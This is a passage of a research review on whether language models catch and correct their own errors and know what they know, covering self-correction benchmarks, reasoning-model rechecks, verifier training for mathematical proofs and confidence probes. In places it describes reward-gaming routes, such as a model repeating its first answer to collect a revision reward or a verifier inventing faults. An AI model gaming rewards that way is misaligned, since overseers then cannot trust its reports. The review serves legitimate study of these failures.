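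When a model can also revise right answers, the new errors can cancel out the corrections. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 1B turned about as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right, especially on harder problems. Larger models in the same family did better. Chen and colleagues found the same contrast between smaller and larger models after excluding unreadable answers. Their models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters often changed the substance of an answer, often for the worse, while those with 4 to 12 billion mostly kept it the same.

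Small models can also fail by never revising. In Reflexion, the model checks its own answer and tries again only if it marks the answer wrong. In Mirzaei's tests, the 1.5B model marked every answer correct, though roughly half of its MATH-500 answers were wrong. It therefore never made a second attempt, and the reflection step changed nothing.

### Revising only the doubtful answers

If revision damages right answers, one remedy is to revise only the answers that look doubtful. Suppose a confidence score flags a share $t_w$ of the wrong answers and a share $t_r$ of the right ones, and the model revises only those. Chen and colleagues give the change in accuracy, which in this notation is

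$$p' - p = (1-p)\,t_w\,r - p\,t_r\,d.$$

If flagged answers are repaired and spoiled at the same rates as the rest, this is positive when

$$\frac{t_w}{t_r} > \frac{p\,d}{(1-p)\,r}.$$

Revising only the answers that a score flags improves accuracy if the score flags wrong answers sufficiently more often than right ones. The ratio of those two rates must exceed the number of answers that revising everything would spoil, divided by the number it would repair. For Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, that threshold is 159/122, or 1.3, a modest requirement that a score would have had to exceed to turn the model's loss into a gain.

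Zhang trained filters to decide whether to revise an answer, using signals available after the first answer, such as its confidence and format. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, accuracy was 80.8% when every first answer was kept, 72.3% when every one was revised, and 86.0% with the filter. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, a test of causal reasoning, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but with the filter it stayed at 56.1%. Zhang treats the filter results as exploratory because the surviving records do not always show that the filter was tested on questions that were not used to build it.

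Chen and colleagues are more pessimistic. In their tests with format effects removed, the smallest models made many errors, but their confidence was too poor a guide to which answers to revise. Confidence was a better guide for the larger models, but there was almost nothing for revision to improve. Using confidence to filter which answers to revise looked marginally worthwhile for only one combination of model and task, and the gain there was negligible on held-out test questions.

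## Why do models miss their own errors, and can training change that?

Revising only doubtful answers works only if the model can identify them. Models sometimes fail to correct errors even when they have the knowledge to do so, and Tsui used Self-Correction Bench to measure how often this happens with planted errors.

### The same error in two places

As the 1 + 1 = 3 example showed, a model may correct an error in the user's message but ignore the same error in its own reply. To set up the second case, the software starts the model's reply with "The answer is 3.", as if the model had written it, and the model continues from there. The two versions differ only in the position of the marker that opens the model's turn.

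Let $A_{\text{own}}$ be the share of cases in which a model reaches the right answer after an error in its own reply, and $A_{\text{user}}$ the share after the same error in the user's message. The benchmark's score is

$$\text{gap} = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{user}}}.$$

A gap of 0 means the model recovers equally often from errors in the user's message and errors in its own reply, and a gap of 1 means it never recovers from errors in its own reply. On very easy questions, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered from 99.7% of the errors in the user's message and 42.7% of those in its own reply, so its gap was 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 0.57.

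Tsui used three sets of errors. SCLI5 ("Self-Correct Like I am 5") has 286 simple questions, such as which letter comes after A, each with a wrong answer. GSM8K-SC has 1,313 worked solutions to school mathematics problems, each with a mistake inserted by GPT-4.1. PRM800K-SC has 448 solutions to harder problems, with actual mistakes made by language models. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of 14 open models without reasoning training.

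| Test set | Error in the model's reply | The same, followed by "Wait" | Error in the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 49.9 | 95.7 | 91.0 |
| GSM8K-SC | 18.3 | 79.6 | 88.1 |
| PRM800K-SC | 20.0 | 50.4 | 62.0 |

The average gap was 64.5%. It was about as large, 62.8%, when Tsui tested a few of the models on logic puzzles and on tracking shuffled objects. Models varied widely, though. On SCLI5, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own reply, while Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, recovered from 0.4%.

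Tsui acknowledges that the test can't separate the effect of whose error it is from the effect of a fresh turn. The model gets a fresh turn when the error is in the user's message, but an error in its own reply comes at the end of something that looks finished. The model may therefore fail to correct the error less because it is its own than because the reply seems complete. The self-critique prompts in the experiments on second looks also give the model a fresh turn, so they probably remove part of the gap between the two cases before the model starts writing.

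### What ordinary training leaves out

An early error in a reply tends to lead to others. If a model begins its answer to "Is 97 a prime number?" with "No", the most natural continuation is a pair of factors, and since 97 has none other than 1 and itself, the model makes them up. Researchers call this hallucination snowballing. It explains how an error grows, but not why the same model points out the error when it is in someone else's message.

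Tsui thinks models miss their own errors because they rarely see corrections during post-training. Tsui's evidence is a count of words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on". In five datasets that developers use to train ordinary chat models, the median example has none of these words and at least 95% of examples have no more than one. In two datasets of text written by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170. Part of this difference must come from length, since reasoning models write much longer answers. But the explanation is plausible, because people who write or rate example answers prefer polished ones, and a model trained on their answers and ratings learns to state an answer and stop.

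If a model has the knowledge to correct its own errors and lacks only the habit, a small prompt should be enough. Tsui added the single word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply, with no further training, and the average gap fell by 89.3%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. On SCLI5, accuracy after "Wait" was higher than when the error was in the user's message.

Tsui also tested the training explanation directly by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections. More than 98% of the examples were unrelated to mathematics, yet the gap on the three test sets fell by an average of 76.0%. On GSM8K-SC, the model's accuracy after errors in its own reply rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. The percentage reduction somewhat overstates the improvement, because the gap is measured relative to accuracy after errors in the user's message,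 which fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. Measured against the original 65.2%, the remaining gap on GSM8K-SC would be 44% instead of 35%, so most of the improvement is still real.

In the last test, Tsui looked inside two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each token a model reads, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Tsui recorded these at the last token of each error, once with the error in the model's reply and once with it in the user's message, and averaged the differences. This average gives a direction in the space of activations that represents whose turn it is. Tsui then put errors back in the model's reply and shifted the activations at a single layer along this direction, towards those for a user's message.

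Llama's accuracy on GSM8K-SC rose from 1.9% to 25.8% with a moderate shift, while a shift of the same size in a random direction left it at 1.9%. Qwen's accuracy rose from 19.0% to 60.8% with a larger shift. The direction came from GSM8K-SC alone, but it also worked on the harder PRM800K-SC errors. It had no clear effect for Qwen on SCLI5, where the gap was already small. Even the most effective shift left accuracy well below the level for errors in the user's message. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, so the word must work in some other way. Tsui suggests that models learn in pre-training that a fresh evaluation usually follows such words.

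### What happens with a model's real errors

Tsui's headline figure comes from planted errors, most of which the model probably would not have made itself. Tsui therefore also collected wrong answers that three small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, had given and left uncorrected. When a model received its own wrong answer in a user's message, it reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the source of the errors. On mathematics problems, excluding the two hardest sources raised the share to between 10.5% and 12.5%. Roughly nine in ten of these errors therefore went uncorrected both in the model's own answer and in a user's message.

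Problem difficulty helps explain the contrast with the 88.1% for planted errors on school mathematics. GPT-4.1 planted those errors in problems that most of the models can solve, while a model's own errors fall mainly on problems that are hard for it. Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that the model had the knowledge to catch, since even with that knowledge it could fail to correct an error in the user's message. However, in some of the successes, the model may have solved the problem again without finding the original error.

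Even if a prompt such as "Wait" made a model treat its own errors exactly as it treats a user's, the model would repair only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. By the break-even rule, a model that starts at 80% accuracy would then gain only if the prompt spoiled less than 1.1% of its right answers at the low end of that range, or less than 2.7% at the high end. Self-Correction Bench doesn't measure how often "Wait" spoils a right answer, because every item starts with an error.

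d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, did measure this. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, with reinforcement learning, and at regular points in the training they had it answer each problem twice. The second time they added the words "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Over 320,000 pairs of mathematics answers, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with 50,574 answers repaired and 23,500 spoiled.

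The prompt repaired about twice as many answers as it spoiled because the model started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. It repaired about 23% of the wrong answers and spoiled about 23% of the right ones. Equal rates pull accuracy towards 50%, which helps a model that starts at 32%. At the same rates, a model that started at 80% would fall to about 66%. A stronger model would surely have different rates, but we can infer little from the gain in this experiment about how the same prompt would affect it. On cryptic crossword clues, the prompt repaired 5,380 answers and spoiled 5,004, and accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point. The prompt helped more on the answers where the model's next-token probabilities were most spread out, which fits the earlier point that only doubtful answers are worth revising.

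### How self-checking arises in training

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar et al., 2024) introduced SCoRe, an early method for training self-correction directly. The model answers a question, then tries again with its first answer in view, and the training rewards a correct second attempt. A model could earn this reward by giving its best answer first and repeating it, so SCoRe adds a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro accept that such methods can train self-correction, but ask how much of the change is in the model's reasoning and how much is only in language that sounds reflective.

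Developers of reasoning models have mostly used a simpler method, basing the reward on the final answer and not on how the model reaches it. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method for its model R1 in January 2025 and reported an "aha moment" in which the model stopped partway through a problem, wrote "Wait" and re-evaluated its approach. Many readers took this as a sign that reinforcement learning had created a new ability.

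Later work found self-reflection in models that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes an earlier study that found it at "epoch 0", before this training began. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that base models sometimes already check their own work, and that reinforcement learning doesn't always make this much more common. In *Logic-RL* (2025), the frequency of words associated with reflection changed steadily during training, with no sudden jump.

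A model's starting habits seem to strongly affect how much it improves with training. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) compares two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, under the same kind of training. Qwen already tended to verify its steps and abandon failing approaches, and it improved dramatically. Llama seldom did either, before or during training. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model does, so it can't strengthen a habit that never appears in a successful answer.

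All this fits Tsui's account, in which pre-training gives models the ability to correct errors and training on polished example answers keeps them from using it. The reasoning models in Tsui's tests had little or no gap, and a few did slightly better with errors in their own reply. When QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, continued from a planted error in GSM8K-SC, its first word was "Wait" 72.5% of the time. The Qwen3 models allow a cleaner comparison, because the same model with the same training can run in a reasoning mode or an ordinary mode. After planted errors in its own reply, Qwen3-14B averaged 84.3% with reasoning on and 11.7% with it off. Adding "Wait" in the ordinary mode raised the 11.7% to 86.8%.

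### Do the checks change the answer?

Those errors were planted. When a reasoning model works on a problem by itself, most of its checks confirm what it has already written. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They found every point in the reasoning where a model reached a possible final answer, then looked at whether the next answer was different. More than 90% of the time, it repeated the previous one, right or wrong. In most cases, changes from a wrong answer to a right one made up less than 2% of these transitions. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of all tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points to accuracy.

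Most of these first answers were right, so confirming them wasn't a failure. A fairer measure is the share of wrong first answers that the model corrects. Kang and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate for Qwen3-8B. Its average accuracy was 80.9% when they stopped it at its first answer and 84.7% when it ran to the end. The further checking therefore removed 3.8 of a possible 19.1 points, or about a fifth of the errors, which is worthwhile even though it uses many tokens. The estimate is probably a little high, because the program that detected the first answer must sometimes have stopped the model too soon.

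Checks on intermediate steps follow a similar pattern. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to classify the steps in four models' reasoning, separating changes of strategy from "rechecks", in which the model goes over something it has already worked out. Between 85% and 95% of rechecks found nothing wrong. Models also reflected more on easier problems, where there was less to find, as Kang and colleagues had also found. The amount of checking is therefore a poor guide to how much a problem needs.

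Long and colleagues then tried to remove the useless checks. Their program detects when a sentence begins a recheck and looks up similar rechecks from earlier problems. If those almost never found an error, it inserts a short remark that moves the model on to its next step. This cut token use by up to 20.3% with about the same accuracy, so many of the rechecks were unnecessary. Records of past checks were also a better predictor of a new check's value than the model's own inclination to check.

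In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) present the strongest evidence that self-checks do some good. They split 1,260 pieces of written reasoning into about 248,000 steps and had Google's Gemini models label each step and its links to earlier ones. In one case, a model calculating the weight of a chemical group wrote 31, then "Wait", and correctly recalculated it as 45. Models made an average of 19.1 checks per problem on steps they had just written, such as this one, and 6.1 on finished answers.

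When such a check ended in an explicit correction, the new step was right 84% of the time, while the step it replaced had been right 64% of the time. The new step was also more likely to contribute to a correct final answer (20% against 5%). These figures leave out checks that changed nothing, so they are compatible with Long and colleagues' finding that most checks confirm the existing work and the few that change something usually improve it. The labelling model labelled nearly two-thirds of the replaced steps as right, so a correction doesn't reliably show that there was an error.

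Correcting an error often leaves the final answer unchanged, because many errors don't affect it. In the reasoning models that Lee and colleagues examined, 79.6% of wrong steps did not contribute to an answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning. Another 6.0% contributed to an answer that was still right, and only 14.4% led to a wrong answer. The models' comments on their own steps also correlated with accuracy. Steps that drew a positive comment were right 78.1% of the time, compared with 66.2% for an uncertain comment and 45.6% for a negative one.

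When a model completely changes its approach partway through a problem, its answer is less likely to be right. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found such changes in about 6% of more than a million pieces of reasoning. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 14.4% of the time when it changed approach and 32.7% when it didn't. Problem difficulty explains part of this gap, but about 8 percentage points remained when the researchers compared answers to the same problem. The change itself may not cause the errors. A model may change approach because its first attempt is already going badly, and the new approach may come too late or be no better.

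### Better first answers or better corrections?

If most checks only confirm the first answer, checking may not explain why models trained to write long, self-checking answers do so much better. To find out why, Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models on sets of solutions, cutting off each set at a different appearance of the answer, from the first to the sixth. All the sets had the same number of tokens. Models trained on the longest solutions scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Of this gain, 3.75 points came from better first answers and 0.3 from later corrections. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. In one 32-billion-parameter model, it raised the accuracy of first answers by 4.6 points and the contribution of later checking by 0.3.

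Kang and colleagues also varied the share of training solutions in which the model had corrected a wrong answer, from none to all. A wrong answer had about a 4% to 6% chance of being followed by a right one, with no clear difference between the mixes. Two differences between the studies may explain why Tsui, by contrast, found that 5,306 examples with corrections closed most of the gap. All the solutions that Kang and colleagues used included some checking, even those in which every check confirmed a right answer, so every version of the training could teach the habit of checking. Tsui also measured recovery from planted errors, while Kang and colleagues measured recovery from the model's own. Together, the results suggest that a model picks up the habit from a modest number of examples, but that these examples do much less to improve its ability to find errors it is inclined to make.

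### Training a model to judge its own answers

One way to train that ability is to reward the judgement itself. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of three small Qwen2.5 models in two ways. They rewarded some copies for solving mathematics problems. They showed other copies their own earlier answers and rewarded them only for saying correctly whether each answer was right. Half of the answers in each batch were right, so a model couldn't succeed by approving everything.

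Learning to solve problems did little to improve judgement. On a test of judging another model's solutions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 45.6% before training, 46.0% after learning to solve and 62.3% after learning to judge. Learning to solve lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's score. Learning to judge, however, improved solving about as much as direct practice did. Across six sets of problems, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.4% after learning to judge and 38.9% after learning to solve, and the version that learned to judge used about a quarter as many tokens. The results varied by set, and on one set of competition problems the version that learned to judge scored 11.7%, compared with 18.1% for the version that learned to solve.

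To test whether learning to judge also helped the models solve problems, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 plant mistakes in partly finished solutions to 1,545 problems and asked the models to continue. The models that had learned to judge recovered clearly more often than the others. The errors were again planted, and all the models were small, so the test doesn't show how well larger models would learn to catch their own errors.

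DeepSeek tried a similar idea at much larger scale, on mathematical proofs. A proof has no final number to compare with an answer key, and a computer couldn't check these proofs mechanically because they were in ordinary language. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the first version of the model was asked to write a proof and then assess it, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier, another language model, easily found flaws. The model could improve the proof once it had the verifier's comments.

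The verifier came first. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, or 0 for fatally flawed. The verifier learned to write a review and predict this score. If the true score was $s$ and the prediction $s'$, its reward was

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|.$$

A verifier can earn this reward by correctly giving a bad proof 0 while listing faults that aren't there. The researchers therefore trained a second check, which they call meta-verification, to judge whether the faults listed in a review exist and justify the score. When the verifier's reward also depended on this judgement, the second check's average quality rating for its reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

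The model that writes the proofs then learned to grade itself by the same standard. After each proof $Y$ it writes a review $Z$ with a score of its own, and if both are in the required format, its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z, \qquad R_Z = R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}.$$

Here $R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $R_{\text{score}}$ measures how close the model's own score is to the verifier's, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the quality of the model's review. If the review is otherwise perfect, the rewards are as follows.

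| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

When a model has written a worthless proof, admitting it is better than claiming success. The researchers wanted the model to go further, by finding and fixing the flaw before it finished.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new examples. Shao and colleagues had it review each new proof many times and used the second check to confirm any faults it reported. A proof counted as correct only if it had no confirmed faults. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced labelling by mathematicians, and spot checks showed that its labels agreed well with expert judgement. But people had originally set the standard, so the model learned to check itself from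 outside feedback.

With this training, self-review improved the proofs. On problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, proof quality rose as the researchers allowed more rounds of review and revision, up to eight attempts in all. The proofs that the model scored highest were also much better than the average. DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs in that experiment, so an error that both models tend to overlook would not have shown up.

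Human experts graded the competition results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. It used far more computation than reviewing one answer once would take. For each problem, it started with 64 proofs and 64 reviews of each, then rewrote the best proofs using the reviews that reported faults. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds, stopping earlier if a proof passed all 64 reviews. When it didn't fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its own proof.

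## Does a model know what it knows?

Choosing which answers to revise or have a person check requires a score for how doubtful each answer is. Researchers get this score in four main ways. They ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, look up the probabilities of the words in its answer, repeat the question to see how often the answers agree, or train a small classifier on the model's internal activity.

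### Where a confidence score comes from

Asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage is the easiest of these methods. It takes one more line in the prompt and a few more tokens, and it works with any chatbot. But the percentage is also generated text, and unless training has tied it to the model's success rate, it may have little to do with whether the answer is right.

Word probabilities take no extra computation, since the model already calculates them in order to write, though some companies don't release them. They mix doubt about a fact with doubt about how to phrase it. For example, a model that always names Washington as the first US president still has to divide its probability between "Washington", "George Washington" and longer versions. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that reasoning models usually commit to an answer in their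 written working, so the words of the final answer tend to have a high probability whether they are right or wrong.

Repeating the question gets around the phrasing problem if the software groups the answers by meaning before counting them. The best-known method is semantic entropy. The software draws $K$ answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the semantic entropy is

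$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

Suppose a model answers the same question about a founding year ten times, giving 1912 seven times, 1921 twice and 1902 once. The entropy of these answers is 0.80. *HalluScan* (2026) divides this by the largest possible value, here $\ln 10$, which gives 0.35 on a scale from 0 (all the same) to 1 (all different).

This requires generating ten full answers instead of one, plus the comparisons. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) had GPT-4.1 compare every pair of answers, and ten answers make 45 pairs. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes a version that needs less computation, which compares each new answer with just one member of each existing group.

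*HalluScan* treats low entropy as a sign that an answer has a factual basis. It often is, but a model that gives the same wrong year ten times also has an entropy of 0. Tan and colleagues' disagreement detector did slightly worse than chance on self-consistent errors like this.

A classifier that reads a model's internal activity, usually called a probe, needs only one answer and very little computation. But it requires access to the model's activations, which outsiders have only for open models, and someone has to train it. It is usually trained on answers already marked right or wrong. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids the marking by training the probe to predict semantic entropy. The probe takes much less computation than measuring semantic entropy directly, but it presumably has the same trouble detecting self-consistent errors.

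### "Is this answer true?" and "Can I answer this?"

Much of this work goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which separates two questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether a given answer is true, scored as P(True). This is a question about the world, so any model could try to judge it. The other is whether a model can answer a question, scored as P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". This depends on what that particular model has learned.

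P(True) is the probability a model gives to "(A) True" when it is shown its own answer to a question and asked to choose between "(A) True" and "(B) False". With no worked examples in the prompt, typical scores were close to 50% and poorly calibrated. They improved with examples, and also when the model first saw several of its own attempts. In one illustration, the prompt asks who the third US president was, lists five "brainstormed ideas", in which Thomas Jefferson appears twice and James Monroe once, and then asks whether Monroe is right. The list may help because it shows the model how much its answers agree.

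P(IK) is predicted from the question alone, without a proposed answer. The researchers had their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, write 30 answers to each trivia question. The target for each question was the share of answers that were right, so 20 right answers gave a target of two-thirds. They then added a small extra output to the model and trained it to predict this share. The table gives the AUROC for separating questions that the model usually got right from the rest.

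| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, stories and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia carried over well to arithmetic but only weakly to story completion, code and school mathematics. Calibration carried over worse than ranking. On story completion, the model trained on trivia gave low scores to nearly everything.

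These results don't show whether the model learned anything about itself, because it could do well by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of about equal ability trained on different text. Each was slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other's. A score for general difficulty would still be useful, but it would miss gaps specific to one model.

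### What a model learns when it trains to predict its accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) examined what this kind of training teaches in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*. They trained ten small open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered without written reasoning, so the researchers could read the probability of every option directly instead of estimating it from repeated answers.

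They defined accuracy on a question as the probability that the model gives to the right option. Output consistency measures how concentrated the probabilities are, whichever option they favour. With $M$ options and entropy $H$, it is

$$\mathrm{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}.$$

Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and the others 1% each. Its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is right, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

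Each model read a question and the answer options, then predicted its own accuracy before answering. Training penalised the squared difference between predicted and actual accuracy. The researchers tested the models on whole topics kept out of training: ophthalmology, physiology and skin in medicine, and multiplication by a one-digit number in arithmetic.

Before training, the percentages the models stated in text had an average correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. After training, the correlation was 0.73, but this was measured with a probe, so some of the difference may come from the change of method. An untrained probe gives arbitrary numbers, so it could not provide a useful baseline.

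The trained predictions followed output consistency more closely than accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on the unseen medical topics, they had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Yax and colleagues plotted each question's predicted accuracy against its true accuracy. Perfect predictions would lie on a rising diagonal, but the points form a U, with high predicted accuracy both for questions the model usually got right and for questions it usually got wrong.

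The model predicts high accuracy for the questions at the right of the plot, which it reliably gets right. It predicts lower accuracy for those in the middle, where it spreads its probability over several options. At the far left, where accuracy is close to zero, many of its predictions are high again. A model with no preference among four options would have 25% accuracy, so accuracy near zero means the model puts nearly all its probability on a wrong option. Its answers are then highly consistent, and its predicted accuracy follows that consistency. The model never predicts an accuracy below 25%, although its actual accuracy is lower than that on many questions.

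A model can therefore be about as consistent on a question it reliably gets wrong as on one it knows. Sending a human expert only the questions it answers inconsistently would miss many of these errors, as with the hate-speech filter. The score's correlation with accuracy is still as high as 0.81 because a competent model is usually right when it is consistent. Consistency is a poorer sign of accuracy in subjects where the model is weaker, so the score is least reliable in the subjects where people most need a warning.

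On arithmetic the pattern reversed: the same model's predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84), so it did predict its confident errors there. Yax and colleagues attribute this to how close the test questions were to the training questions. The model had trained on adding one-digit numbers and on multiplying by larger numbers. The test task, multiplying by one-digit numbers, falls between those two, while ophthalmology is much further from surgery or psychiatry.

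Further tests support this explanation. When models were trained on arithmetic, their predictions tracked their accuracy on arithmetic but their consistency on medical and academic questions. When models were trained on medical or academic questions, their predictions tracked consistency on every set, including arithmetic. Across 38,581 test questions, the less similar a question was to the training questions, the more closely the predictions tracked consistency. The predictions also began to track consistency early in training. They began to track accuracy later, and only on questions similar to the training questions.

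Yax and colleagues interpret the two patterns as two kinds of self-knowledge. Output consistency is a property of the model's current state, so the model has access to it for any question. But the model can learn how accurate it is only from a record of its marked answers, as an outside observer could. If it has learned a false statement as firmly as a true one, nothing in its current state distinguishes the two. On this view, training can teach a model to flag its confident errors only on subjects close to those where someone has already marked its answers.

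All ten models were small, and the researchers had to compress them to run them. The experiment also excluded written reasoning, which might sometimes expose a false belief by contradicting it. The 0.94 and 0.81 figures may not hold for a current frontier model, but the reason for the U shape doesn't depend on a model's size.

### Predicting failure from internal activity

A probe can also read a whole answer as the model writes it. Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, built such a probe, called Gnosis, which has about 5 million parameters and leaves the language model unchanged. It takes the activations from the model's last layer and its attention maps, which record how much each token draws on each earlier one. It compresses both to a fixed size, so judging a long answer takes no more compute than judging a short one. It then estimates the probability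 that the answer is right.

The researchers trained a separate version of Gnosis for each model on that model's own answers to about 14,000 math problems and 40,000 trivia questions. A program marked these answers against the answer key. For the largest model, gpt-oss-20B, generating the answers and training on them cost about $25 in computing. The table shows AUROC for Qwen3 1.7B's answers.

| Method | Competition mathematics | Trivia | Academic subjects |
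|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of token probabilities | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Probe on the last token of the answer | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Separate 8-billion-parameter scoring model | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Gnosis | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

The advantage over the single-token probe suggests that signs of error are spread through the answer. But Gnosis has no stored facts to check answers against, and it didn't beat every outside judge. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.90 on the same trivia answers, and on mathematics answers by gpt-oss-20B it scored 0.92 to Gnosis's 0.85.

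Gnosis reached nearly its full accuracy after processing only 40% of an answer. Software could therefore save computation by stopping a failing attempt or passing the problem to a stronger model. The result also suggests that Gnosis often isn't detecting a particular mistake, which in many answers may not have happened yet. It is probably detecting, in part, that the problem is hard for the model. A version trained on the 1.7-billion-parameter model also worked well on a related 4-billion-parameter model, scoring 0.93 on mathematics against 0.96 for a version trained on the larger model's own answers. A signal that transfers between models can't consist only of what one of them knows, which is the same difficulty Kadavath and colleagues faced.

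Gnosis's accuracy was lowest on academic subjects, which its training did not include. That fits Yax and colleagues' finding that a model's ability to judge its own accuracy carries over poorly to questions unlike those in its training. Ghasemabadi and Niu didn't report results for self-consistent errors separately, so the high averages don't show how many of these errors Gnosis catches.

### Models that act on their confidence

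When a model states its confidence as a percentage, it may not use all the information it has about its chances of being right. To look for such unused information, *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) borrowed from research on animals, which can't report their confidence but can decline a difficult trial. Ackerman used two games to test 17 set-ups of models released between February 2024 and August 2025.

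In the Delegate Game, a model tries to maximise its team's score by either answering each question or passing it to a teammate, whose record on earlier questions is in the prompt. If each would get 60% of the questions right, and the teammate would do equally well on the questions the model would miss, then passing exactly those questions to the teammate would give the team a score of $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.6$, or 84%. Passing questions at random would give an expected score of 60%.

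Ackerman had recorded which questions each model got right when it answered alone, and measured how well this predicted its choices in the game. Because a model might pass on questions that look hard, Ackerman removed the effect of visible cues such as topic and length. The remaining partial correlation was at most 0.3 across all the models and four sets of questions, where 1 would be perfect. Many models showed a real effect, and newer models generally did better, but few showed it on every set.

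Whether a model answers correctly is a rough measure of its confidence, because it may be confidently wrong. For models whose probabilities are available, Ackerman also compared their choices with how spread out their probabilities were. The best correlation rose to nearly 0.5. So some models do act on something related to their own uncertainty, but this uncertainty only imperfectly predicts whether their answers are right.

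Models also relied on misleading cues. Several were more likely to delegate factual questions that asked for a number, although they were better than average at those. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction, with models delegating more of the questions they were better at or fewer of those they were worse at. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team scored higher than the better of its two players would have alone, by 5.4 points on science questions and 8.6 on short factual ones.

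The tendency to delegate also varied between models. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an earlier account of the games, reports that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too many questions and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash too few. In Ackerman's later tests, OpenAI's models nearly always leaned towards answering, which Ackerman suspects comes from post-training. A model with such a bias could have a good internal signal of what it knows and still use it poorly, whether it is deciding to delegate a question or to decline it outright.

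The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The software repeats a question from an earlier test and states that the model's previous answer was wrong, but doesn't show that answer. To avoid repeating it, the model has to work out what it would have said. Rewording a prompt can change an answer by itself, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version in which the earlier response was "lost in transmission". If $c$ is the share of answers that change after the model is told it was wrong, and $c_0$ the share in the neutral version, the score is

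$$\mathrm{lift} = \frac{c - c_0}{1 - c_0}.$$

A model that changes 50% of its answers in the game and 20% in the neutral version scores 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. The best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

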